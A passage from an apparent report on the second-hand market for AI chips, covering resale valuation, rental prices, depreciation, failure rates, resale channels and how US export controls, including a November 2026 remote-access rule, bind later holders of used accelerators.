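Suppose the first owner bought the chip for $30,000 with a five-year loan at 11%, roughly the rate on CoreWeave's 2024 loan. The payments are about $8,100 a year, or $2,000 more than the chip earns. The owner defaults, and someone else buys the chip for $10,000. With the same customers and running costs, the second owner makes a return of about 38% a year. The second owner does not take on the first owner's loan, so it can run chips that the first could not afford to keep. If many neoclouds failed, much of their computing power would therefore probably return to use quickly. Rents could also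 fall, because the new owners could undercut rivals that are still paying for their hardware.

### Rents and resale prices

Rent is the hardest number in the formula to determine, and most published figures come from companies with an interest in the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud providers, but SemiAnalysis also sells the data and arranges rentals. Ornn, whose figures appear in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), runs a trading platform for computing power. Barkr, which published *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), values chips for lenders. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* is more sceptical, but uses prices from Silicon Data, another index company. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two kinds of rental measure for the same week.

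| Date | H100 rent per hour | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About $8 | Peak rate | Barkr |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's cloud rate | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions | EconoTimes |
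| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate | EconoTimes |

The two October figures differ by 29%. If the other assumptions above stay the same, a used H100 is worth about $24,000 using the lower figure and about $35,000 using the higher one. The transaction figure is the safer guide because, according to SemiAnalysis, cloud providers tend to leave their advertised prices unchanged for long periods, and customers negotiate most large rentals privately, for terms of six months or more.

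Almost everyone agrees that rents rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to AI agents, image and video generation, the spread of open models, and a jump in memory prices that made new servers so expensive that some operators postponed buying them. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that in October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, citing Ornn, said H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%, and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. All these firms gain from high prices or busy trading, but their figures are consistent with CoreWeave's account of renting out old chips again at higher rates. The investment firm Research Affiliates put H100 rents below $1 in early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the rents above $2 that SemiAnalysis found in its surveys at the time.

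Barkr argues that resale prices no longer follow rents. Its quality-adjusted index of used-chip prices reached a record 118.2 in March 2026 (July 2024 = 100), even though H100 rents were 60% to 70% below their 2024 peak. Barkr says this is because owners pay extra for control of their hardware. A simpler explanation is that buyers never expected peak rents to last. The formula values an H100 rented at $8 an hour for three years at about $98,000, but used ones never sold for much more than $50,000. Barkr's index and SemiAnalysis' contract rents also both rose between December 2025 and March 2026. A lender who followed Barkr's advice to ignore rents would be taking a risk.

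Prices for the chips themselves vary even more. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Cambridge and Oxford built a 128-chip cluster entirely from second-hand parts and tracked eBay prices. By March 2026, an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory sold for $1,900, down from $12,000 at launch. The paper's cost comparison, however, uses $5,800 for an A100. *Secondary GPU Markets*, a guide from the vendor Introl, gives $8,000 to $12,000 for the 40-gigabyte version, and Barkr gives $10,000 to $15,000 for A100s in general.

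Some of the price difference is the usual gap between what sellers ask and what buyers pay. The chip's form probably matters too. Some A100s are cards that fit an ordinary server, while others are bare modules that need a special board, so most buyers have little use for a loose module. Tested chips with a warranty also cost more than untested ones. ReluTech, a disposal firm, estimates $15,000–$20,000 for refurbished H100s, while Barkr's estimate for the H100 is $25,000–$30,000.

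Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to their eBay data in which chips lose value slowly at first and then increasingly fast. The V100, launched in 2018 at $10,000, had fallen to $60. The same kind of curve would put the A100 at about $280 by March 2027. That looks too low while A100 rents are rising, and it shows the risk of extending a curve based on a few old prices.

### How long a chip stays useful

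The formula also depends on how many years the company expects to use the chip. Companies spread the cost of a machine over its expected years of use, a practice called depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Choosing the longer period raises reported profits without any real change.

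Most large cloud companies assume their servers have a useful life of five or six years. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had settled on six by 2023. (Philpot works for Luxor, which serves bitcoin miners and has an interest in the used-chip trade.) In 2025 Amazon cut the figure to five years for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Among neoclouds, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four.

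The investor Michael Burry thinks depreciating the chips over two or three years would be realistic. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Cooper is more concerned that US rules do not make companies depreciate the parts of a data centre separately, and that a revised estimate changes only future charges.

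Nvidia defends long accounting lives by arguing that old chips are put to new uses. Philpot cites a version of this argument from the analysts theCUBE Research, in which a chip is used to train leading models for two years, to answer users' requests for two more, and then for non-urgent batch work. Mihir Kshirsagar, who wrote the Princeton note in December 2025, accepts that this could happen but says it would justify the accounting only if enough buyers want the old chips at a meaningful price, new chips arrive no faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones, and rents reflect healthy demand.

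He doubted all three. Nvidia's data-centre sales had passed $115 billion a year, and the market for old chips was a fraction of that. Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year, so buyers have to absorb the previous generation's chips before the next one arrives. If they can't, used chips pile up and prices fall until people who could not afford new chips can buy them. Many possible buyers are also possible sellers, because few other companies have the power and cooling to run them. H100s rented for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35, which he took to be little more than their running costs.

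The rise in rents in 2026 has made Kshirsagar's third point out of date. His first two remain open because most of the chips sold since 2024 are still with their first owners. Philpot expects chips bought today to reach the used market between 2028 and 2030. If they all arrive at once, Kshirsagar may still be proved right, but later than he expected.

Kshirsagar's argument about electricity is stronger. If a data centre cannot get more power, it may be worth replacing an old chip that still covers its own costs with something that earns more from the same supply. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts and a B200 server about 14. At Ornn's September rents of $3.28 and $6.75 an hour per chip, the H100 server brought in roughly $2.60 an hour per kilowatt and the B200 server $3.90. The B200 server therefore earned about 50% more from the same power, which is far less than the 25-fold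 gain in efficiency that Kshirsagar cites, and the owner would still have to buy the B200s. The gap in rents could widen once newer chips are easier to get.

Many old chips are still in use. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, Goedecke notes. Ma reports that, according to the research firm Alpine Macro, Google runs seven- or eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) says that the operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, use chips intensively for five or six years and then keep them for several more on lighter work.

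A chip can have a long working life and still lose nearly all its resale value. Microsoft rented out V100s until September 2025, about seven and a half years after launch, and six months later they were selling for $60 each. Cao and colleagues found that running V100s was worthwhile only where electricity was cheap, so the oldest chips may end up there. Rajgopal similarly argues that, in accounting, the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the depreciation is right or that the investment paid off.

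AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation, according to a study by Azeem Azhar cited in Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. The remaining $4 billion had to cover electricity, buildings, staff and interest.

The most pessimistic forecasts have not come true so far. In late 2025, Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson said in an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. At that rate, a $30,000 H100 would sell for $3,000 to $4,500. In 2026, when the H100 was three to four years old, sellers were asking several times that.

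### How often chips fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. TrendForce reports that 148 faults in the chips and 72 in their memory interrupted training over 54 days, an annual rate equivalent to about 9% of the chips. The share of chips permanently lost was probably lower, because not every fault destroys a chip.

Later research suggests that failure rates vary by chip generation and component. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a system with A40, A100 and H100 chips. The average time between errors was over 30 times longer for memory than for the rest of the chip, and the least reliable component was a small built-in processor that manages the chip. Cui estimates that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. According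 to figures cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the A100.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher rate from IBM, whose AI clusters had a monthly hardware failure rate of 2% to 5%. Many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. IBM can get these repairs from its suppliers, but someone who buys from a liquidator may have no repair contract.

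Failures still matter less to a chip's value than rents do. If 9% of the chips in the earlier example died each year and nobody repaired them, the average value would drop from $14,000 to about $11,700. A 25% fall in rent would cost the owner far more. A used chip's history is still worth knowing because chips of the same age may have had very different workloads and cooling, which a buyer cannot see from the outside.

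### Who sells and who buys

According to Philpot, most used chips come from hyperscalers replacing old stock, and others come from companies closing AI projects and bitcoin miners leaving the business.

Disposal firms collect equipment from large companies, wipe it, test it and resell it. They may buy it outright or take a share of the proceeds. Brokers find buyers for chips they may never own or even see. Online marketplaces range from eBay to specialists such as GPU Mart. Auctions are common after bankruptcies, and governments also use them. An owner can also sell a whole cluster privately, sometimes along with its customers and the building lease, so the machines never stop running.

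The last option usually suits a seller with a large, modern cluster. Barkr says an H100 server in a working data centre with secure power is worth more than the same server in a warehouse, because the buyer can rent it out immediately. Barkr benefits from persuading lenders that valuation is complicated, but its claim about location is consistent with the reports of scarce power and with what happened to the bitcoin mines.

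Philpot writes that neoclouds are the main buyers of used accelerators. Universities, smaller companies and customers in countries with few new chips also buy them. In early 2026, a used eight-chip H100 server cost $150,000 to $180,000, while a new B300 server cost about $500,000.

Demand for second-hand A100s and H100s surged in China in 2025 after Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, which relays a report by DigiTimes, firms stripped down used equipment and rebuilt it into cheap systems for running trained models. Buyers apparently accepted that the rebuilt machines were less reliable. When firms move chips between servers, a record that lists only servers no longer shows where those chips are.

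Demand from China complicates the valuation of used chips. Alpine Macro cites it as one reason old chips will hold their value, and expects the black market to keep supplying China. But a bank or bankruptcy trustee cannot lawfully rely on black-market buyers. Barkr advises lenders to lower their estimates of what chips would fetch in a forced sale because US controls have removed China from the legal market. It says many lenders forget to do this.

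### The steps of a sale

A careful sale of used servers follows roughly these steps, though a hurried seller may skip some. Each step creates a different record.

| Step | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The seller lists the servers and, ideally, the serial number of every chip | Asset list |
| Data wiping | Technicians erase or destroy the storage drives | Certificate, usually listing the drives |
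| Testing | Technicians run the chips under heavy load and reject weak ones | Test log, often with each chip's serial number |
| Contract | The parties agree on price, condition and returns | Contract and invoice, sometimes only with model and quantity |
| Removal | Movers disconnect the racks and take them out | Work orders and site exit logs |
| Transport | A carrier delivers the equipment | Waybill and, at a border, a customs declaration |
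| Support | The buyer arranges repairs and software | Service account, if the buyer opens one |

Sellers have the strongest incentive to document data wiping. Compute Law Blog cites Morgan Stanley, which paid $155 million in fines and settlements after it failed to dispose of old equipment properly. The US standards agency NIST publishes guidelines for wiping. But the data that persists is on the storage drives, because an accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A company can therefore have a wiping certificate for every drive it has owned without having a reliable list of its accelerators.

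Testing probably produces the best record of the chips, because software can read the serial number of most data-centre accelerators and a tester needs to know which chip failed. Cao and colleagues stress-tested the used V100s for their cluster, rejected the unsuitable ones and kept 10% extra as spares. Test logs normally stay with the tester or the seller, and the buyer may get only a summary.

Testing also affects the price. Dealers call equipment "used" if they sell it as is, and "refurbished" if they have tested it and perhaps added a warranty. The warranty is often the dealer's own, since the manufacturer's may have expired or may not cover a second owner. Philpot puts the price of a refurbished H100, as a share of the new price, 15 to 25 percentage points above that of a used one.

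Old chips also lose software support. In 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of CUDA, the programming tools that most AI software relies on. Old versions still work, but owners may have to adapt software to run the latest models. Cao and colleagues wrote their own program to divide a model among many weak chips. A company that buys thousands of V100s without similar programming skills may have trouble using them.

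### Racks and TPUs

An eight-chip server is the easiest unit to resell, because many data centres can take one. Barkr says that in its early transactions, eight-chip servers sold about four times as fast as single cards, whose buyers have to find a compatible server.

Nvidia's newest systems are sold in much larger units. The GB300 NVL72 connects 72 chips in a single liquid-cooled rack so that they can work almost like one large chip. Each rack reportedly costs about $6.5 million (TechRadar, *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs*). A second owner needs a floor that can carry the rack, more than 100 kilowatts of power and pipes for the coolant. A tray removed from the rack still needs power and cooling, and it loses its fast connections to the other chips. Fewer companies can buy such a system, and most of them might prefer to take it over where it stands.

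The US government ran into some of these difficulties in 2024 when it auctioned Cheyenne, a liquid-cooled supercomputer that had processors but no AI chips. The buyer had to hire professional movers, find new network cables and deal with leaking coolant connectors, according to PC Gamer's *There's still time to bid on this decommissioned petaflop supercomputer*. Cheyenne had ranked 20th in the world when it was installed in 2017, but the highest bid on the last day of the auction was about $280,000.

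TPUs are even harder to resell. Google designed them for its own data centres, with its own boards, network and software, and has mostly rented them out rather than sold them. An outside buyer would have to reproduce much of that system or get Google's help. Google still uses TPUs from around 2018, which is good evidence of how long they last but not of their resale price, because Google both owns and operates them. If a company that had bought TPUs failed, Google might be one of the few realistic buyers.

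### 9,600 A100s on eBay

In October 2026 Core 4 Solutions, a hardware dealer in Minneapolis, listed 300 racks containing 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs and 4,200 AMD processors on eBay for $59.7 million or best offer. Clubic's *NVIDIA : un supercalculateur géant avec 9 600 GPU A100 vendu sur eBay* reports that the racks came from a hyperscaler, which had probably replaced them with newer equipment, and that the seller did not accept returns.

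The price comes to about $6,200 per chip, including the servers, processors, memory and network equipment. TechRadar estimates that the main components are worth $28.1 million, including $24 million for the A100s, or $2,500 each. The seller was asking more than twice the estimated total. But the estimate leaves out the network, cooling and power equipment, and a complete system should be worth more than loose chips, so the price was not necessarily unreasonable.

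Suppose a buyer could rent out each chip 70% of the time at the December 2025 rate of $1.35 an hour, with running costs of 50 cents an hour. Two years of the resulting profit would be worth about $6,300 per chip at a 15% discount rate, which is close to the asking price. But the buyer would need space for 300 racks, around eight megawatts of power and enough customers for six-year-old chips. Every month spent moving and reinstalling the equipment would reduce the return.

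Core 4 withdrew the offer on 28 October, saying the equipment was no longer available, according to Menow's *9 600 puces Nvidia sur eBay pour 59,7 millions de dollars*. Mint reports that nobody had confirmed a sale. The racks may have gone to a buyer outside eBay, or the previous owner may have changed its mind. The advertisement briefly made one of the largest known lots of used AI chips visible. Press accounts identify the dealer, but not the hyperscaler that used the chips or their current holder.

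### The B300 sell-off

The second case involves nearly new chips. After the US government announced limits on renting chips to Chinese companies on 16 November 2026, an unusual number of Nvidia chips came up for sale. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules* relays a CNBC report based on Jack Duhamel, the president of GPU Mart, and two anonymous sources. Duhamel and one of the anonymous sources said sellers had discussed deals for thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Both anonymous sources said the chips on offer seemed to have been meant for data centres with Chinese customers.

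Duhamel runs a marketplace that profits from such sales, but he said one seller had told GPU Mart that it was selling because of the new rule. Mint notes that no confirmed buyers are named in the reports. Discussions about thousands of chips also do not establish that any were sold, and several brokers may have been offering the same ones.

Data centres with chips already running were looking for new tenants. Ronit Jain, head of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power, said operators in Asia were seeking customers in the United States. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, Liquid Compute's index put the rent for a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 at the end of October but up from $4.55 a year earlier.

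A drop of 7% is small for this market. Ornn's H100 rate had risen by 22% in one month that summer, and at $7.19 a B300 still cost 58% more to rent than a year before. Jain also said that prices had started to fall during October, before the US announcement, so the rule can't explain the whole decline. Nvidia may have contributed, because it had told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

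Whether owners recover what they paid depends largely on whether rents stay near this level. A B300 server sells for about $600,000 outside China, or $75,000 per chip (sellers inside China have reportedly got several times as much). If running costs are $1 an hour and customers rent the chip for 70% of the hours, three years of renting it out at $7.19 an hour is worth about $81,000. At the previous year's rate of $4.55, it would be worth $44,000, and the owner would need several more years of steady rent to recover the purchase price.

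Demand elsewhere may absorb the surplus. Nvidia's then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that customers still wanted more chips than the company could supply. However, Tom's Hardware reports that a Singapore-based data-centre group told the Financial Times it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. If American buyers want the chips in the United States rather than renting them remotely, the owners in Asia will have to ship them.

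## Which legal duties pass to the next holder

An owner in Malaysia with surplus B300s does not need a US export licence to ship them to a buyer in the United States, because US rules on resale abroad cover only movements between foreign countries and transfers within one. But selling them to another company in Malaysia now requires a US licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Malaysia's trade ministry introduced its own requirements for exporting powerful AI chips of US origin in July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

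Whether a legal duty passes to the next holder depends on what the duty attaches to. Export controls attach to the chip and still apply however many times it is sold. Duties under AI development laws attach to the firm that trained or released a model, so they can lapse when the firm closes, and they do not bind a company that only buys its hardware. Generator permits and energy reporting requirements attach to the site, so whoever operates it next has to comply.

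### How export rules apply to a used chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the main US rules, the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover goods in the United States, US-made goods abroad, and foreign-made goods produced with certain US technology. Most of Nvidia's accelerators are made in Taiwan and fall into the last group. A chip remains covered after someone builds it into a foreign server, and the rules make no exception for age or number of previous owners.

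An export is a shipment of goods out of the United States, and a re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. The table uses these terms to show how current rules apply to 1,000 used H100s.

| What happens to the chips | Legal category | Is a US licence necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A Texas liquidator sells them to an Ohio company for use in Ohio | None | No |
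| The Ohio company ships them to Malaysia | Export | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US |
| A Malaysian operator sells them to a Malaysian rival | In-country transfer | Yes, with the same exemption |
| A German insolvency administrator sells them to a German company | In-country transfer | Only if the rules restrict that user or use |
| The German company ships them to Thailand | Re-export | Yes, with the same exemption |
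| The German company keeps them and starts renting 800 to a Chinese company | In-country transfer, because the use has changed | Yes |

Some licence requirements depend only on where the chips are going, while others depend on what the seller knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in the export rules includes being aware that something is highly probable. Investigators can also infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A liquidator selling 1,000 H100s therefore gains no protection by not asking where the buyer intends to take them.

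General Prohibition Ten of the export rules also bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, using or servicing controlled goods if they know that someone has broken the rules in connection with those goods, or is about to. A lender that repossesses chips and learns they were smuggled therefore needs permission from BIS to resell them.

The company that obtained an export licence needs BIS's written approval to transfer it to a buyer, so the buyer cannot assume that the previous owner's licence covers its own plans.

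### When a trustee, lender or auctioneer sells

Export law has no exemption for insolvency. A bankruptcy court can approve a sale of chips free of creditors' claims, but its order does not authorise an export. The automatic stay also does not prevent a government agency from enforcing its regulations, although the agency may have to wait with other creditors to collect a fine.

If a US trustee sells chips to a domestic buyer, the sale is not an export, and the buyer becomes responsible if it later sends them abroad. If the trustee sells directly to a foreign buyer, the trustee is normally the exporter and must determine whether the shipment needs a licence. The foreign buyer can take over that responsibility in writing and act through a US agent.

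Outside the United States, whoever makes the transfer is responsible. A lender that repossesses accelerators in Singapore and sells them there would itself need the licence. The position is less clear if the lender takes the shares of the company that owns the chips. That company still has the chips, so the user may not have changed. But its ultimate parent may now be in another country, and several of the rules depend on where the parent is headquartered.

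An auctioneer usually acts as the seller's agent, so the seller or the buyer would apply for the licence. An auctioneer who knowingly helps with an unlawful sale can still break the rules, and so can a broker who never sees the chips.

A company that buys a whole business may also become liable for its past violations. In 2002 the chemical company Sigma-Aldrich paid $1.76 million to settle charges over illegal exports of biological toxins. Another firm had made some of those exports before Sigma-Aldrich bought its business. A judge had ruled that Sigma-Aldrich could be liable because it had continued substantially the same operations. A company that buys only racks from a liquidator is probably less exposed than one that also takes over the customers, staff and contracts.

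### The November 2026 rule

Since 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to obtain the most advanced chips, even outside China, but many in the industry believed these companies could lawfully rent time on such chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop such rentals. BIS released it in mid-November as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented, and it came into force on 19 November.

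New section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to chips with a combined TPP ("aggregate TPP") of more than 12 million. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts.

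National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips but leaves out the A100. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

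Ninety-five H100 servers are enough to exceed the threshold. They draw about ten kilowatts each, or a little under one megawatt in total, whereas BIS had told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. Seventy-six of the 300 racks of A100s that appeared on eBay in October would also be enough to exceed the threshold.

The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, regardless of how much the data centre owns. A site with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold, but not 800. TPP measures processing speed, not how long the chips are rented, so on the face of it, renting the company 800 for a week requires a licence, while renting it 700 for three years does not.

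Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between sites that work together. "Linked data centres" count as one if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A merger could therefore create a new duty. If two neoclouds each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company, neither exceeds the threshold, but a buyer that acquired both and linked their sites would. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on whether to add the tenants' access together if they are separate Chinese companies.

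The rule also covers indirect use, such as when a Singaporean firm rents the chips and uses them to train or provide a model for a Chinese company. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

### How the rule binds later holders

The most important change for second-hand chips is that BIS treats the start of a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks with the same operator. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer write that this applies to whoever possesses the equipment, including a company that had no part in the original export. US companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

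Suppose a lender takes over 2,000 H100s in Germany from a failed neocloud that had only European tenants. The lender can keep those tenants without a licence, but it needs one to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company, even if it does not buy or move any chips.

A supplier that can ship chips without a licence must now warn the recipient in writing that a later change to restricted use would need BIS's authorisation, and must tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers (National Law Review, 2026). Anyone who resells the chips abroad must pass on the same warning. But the requirement covers only transactions on or after 19 November 2026, so the holder of an H100 delivered in 2023 may never have received a warning, even though the restriction on use now applies to the chip.

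BIS also requires a supplier to obtain enough information about how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

The new rule might make it difficult for a liquidator to sell 1,000 H100s quickly. The highest bidder could be a data centre operator that rents to brokers and does not know who uses its machines. That ignorance would count against the liquidator, who might have to accept a lower bid from a company with better records.

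Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises lenders to examine export compliance before making a loan and to expand the list of events that count as a default. Under such terms, a neocloud that rented too many chips to a Chinese customer could lose its loan as well as face a penalty, and the lender could end up with chips that it needs a licence to resell.

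### The 90-day deadline

A data centre that was already supplying "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that having applied by that date is not enough. BIS decides these applications case by case, and a data centre that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

The rule is unclear about what happens if the data centre changes hands during the 90 days. A buyer could argue that the data centre was already serving its Chinese tenants and can keep them until the deadline. BIS could argue that the sale brought in a new end user and needs its own licence immediately. The first reading seems more natural if the lender or buyer takes over the company along with its chips and contracts, and the second if it buys only the hardware. A careful buyer would ask BIS before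 completing the sale.

### Licences for five countries

BIS separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. The requirement applies to any number of chips and any end use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, but BIS's summary lists only the other five countries.

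No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS. Katten's summary assigns the reporting duty to the recipient, but the firm's detailed account and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assign it to the supplier. A liquidator selling used chips in Singapore to an American cloud company would therefore have to file the report.

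The report is due by the first business day of the next month. National Law Review says it covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export classification, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could learn from a report that an American company had received 2,000 H100s in Johor, but could not use the report to identify one of those chips if it turned up elsewhere.

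The exemption also gives American buyers an advantage in distressed sales in these countries. A Malaysian neocloud that needs cash within weeks can sell to a US hyperscaler straight away, while a local or Japanese bidder must wait for a licence that BIS may refuse. The brokerage CGS International expects US hyperscalers to benefit, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*.

There is also a narrow legal route to China for some older chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, allows case-by-case review of licences for certain less powerful accelerators. Other direct sales to China still face a presumption of refusal. Case-by-case review would probably be of little help to a liquidator who needs money within weeks.

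### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS had previously advised cloud companies that supplying computing capacity was outside its rules, because the supplier does not send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. Anyone who challenges the rule can cite both the earlier advice and BIS's support for the bill.

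The 2018 Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. If an operator gives a new Chinese tenant the use of 800 H100s, BIS can reasonably argue that the chips' end use has changed and that it is regulating the chips rather than the service. This argument is harder to make for a tenant who was there before 19 November, because nothing changes when the tenant stays. WilmerHale also point out that BIS does not identify which prohibition a licence for existing services would lift. The restriction on new tenants therefore looks easier to defend than the 90-day deadline for existing ones.

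A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 Act protects BIS from most of the usual legal challenges to government agencies. A company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Companies that depend on BIS for licences also have reason not to sue it.

Congress could remove the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives approved it by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by 18 November. That day, Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reported that lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass the Act before its current term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

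Section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from 2023, requires a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this always included chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. This claim could affect the resale of existing chips. BIS tells companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

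Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and the history supports the firm's view. BIS's cloud guidance suggested the opposite of those claims. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department's earlier guidance on Chinese firms outside China did not tell data centres to stop using the chips they had.

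Even a doubtful claim can lower the value of used chips. If BIS is right, some suppliers broke the law when they first delivered chips to these data centres, and General Prohibition Ten could bar a buyer who knows this from using or reselling the chips. A buyer considering the B300s that came onto the market in November would want to know who originally ordered them and for whom.

### What the rule leaves unclear

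Law firms that advise operators complain that the rule leaves several basic terms undefined or unclear. BIS does not define "significant volume" for data centres that need a licence within 90 days, although WilmerHale think it probably means the 12 million threshold. Katten find that the rule exempts recommender systems in one place, but its preamble seems to give their operators only 90 days before they need a licence.

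Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in late November that the rule was already in force, but his ministry had not officially notified operators because it was still seeking clarification from Washington. The ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said most operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients, and companies that provide only the building may know little about who uses the chips, The Jakarta Post reports.

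BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, 29 days before existing data centres must have their licences. Even if BIS clarifies the rule, some operators may have to decide whether to drop Chinese tenants before they know exactly what it requires.

### What an Entity List entry does

An Entity List entry applies to a company and bars others from supplying it with controlled goods without a licence, whether it is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. The company's existing chips become harder to maintain, because controlled spare parts and software may also need licences.

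If a listed company fails, a buyer does not become listed by acquiring its chips, and the listing does not generally forbid buying from the company. But the buyer may need a licence because of where the chips are or what it plans to do with them, and it has to consider whether the listed company obtained them lawfully.

Other governments can add their own restrictions after a US listing. On 24 November, the US listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over alleged diversion, and six related entities. Malaysia then told data-centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services (The Straits Times, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). If a landlord ends a listed company's lease as a result, someone has to move or sell the company's chips.

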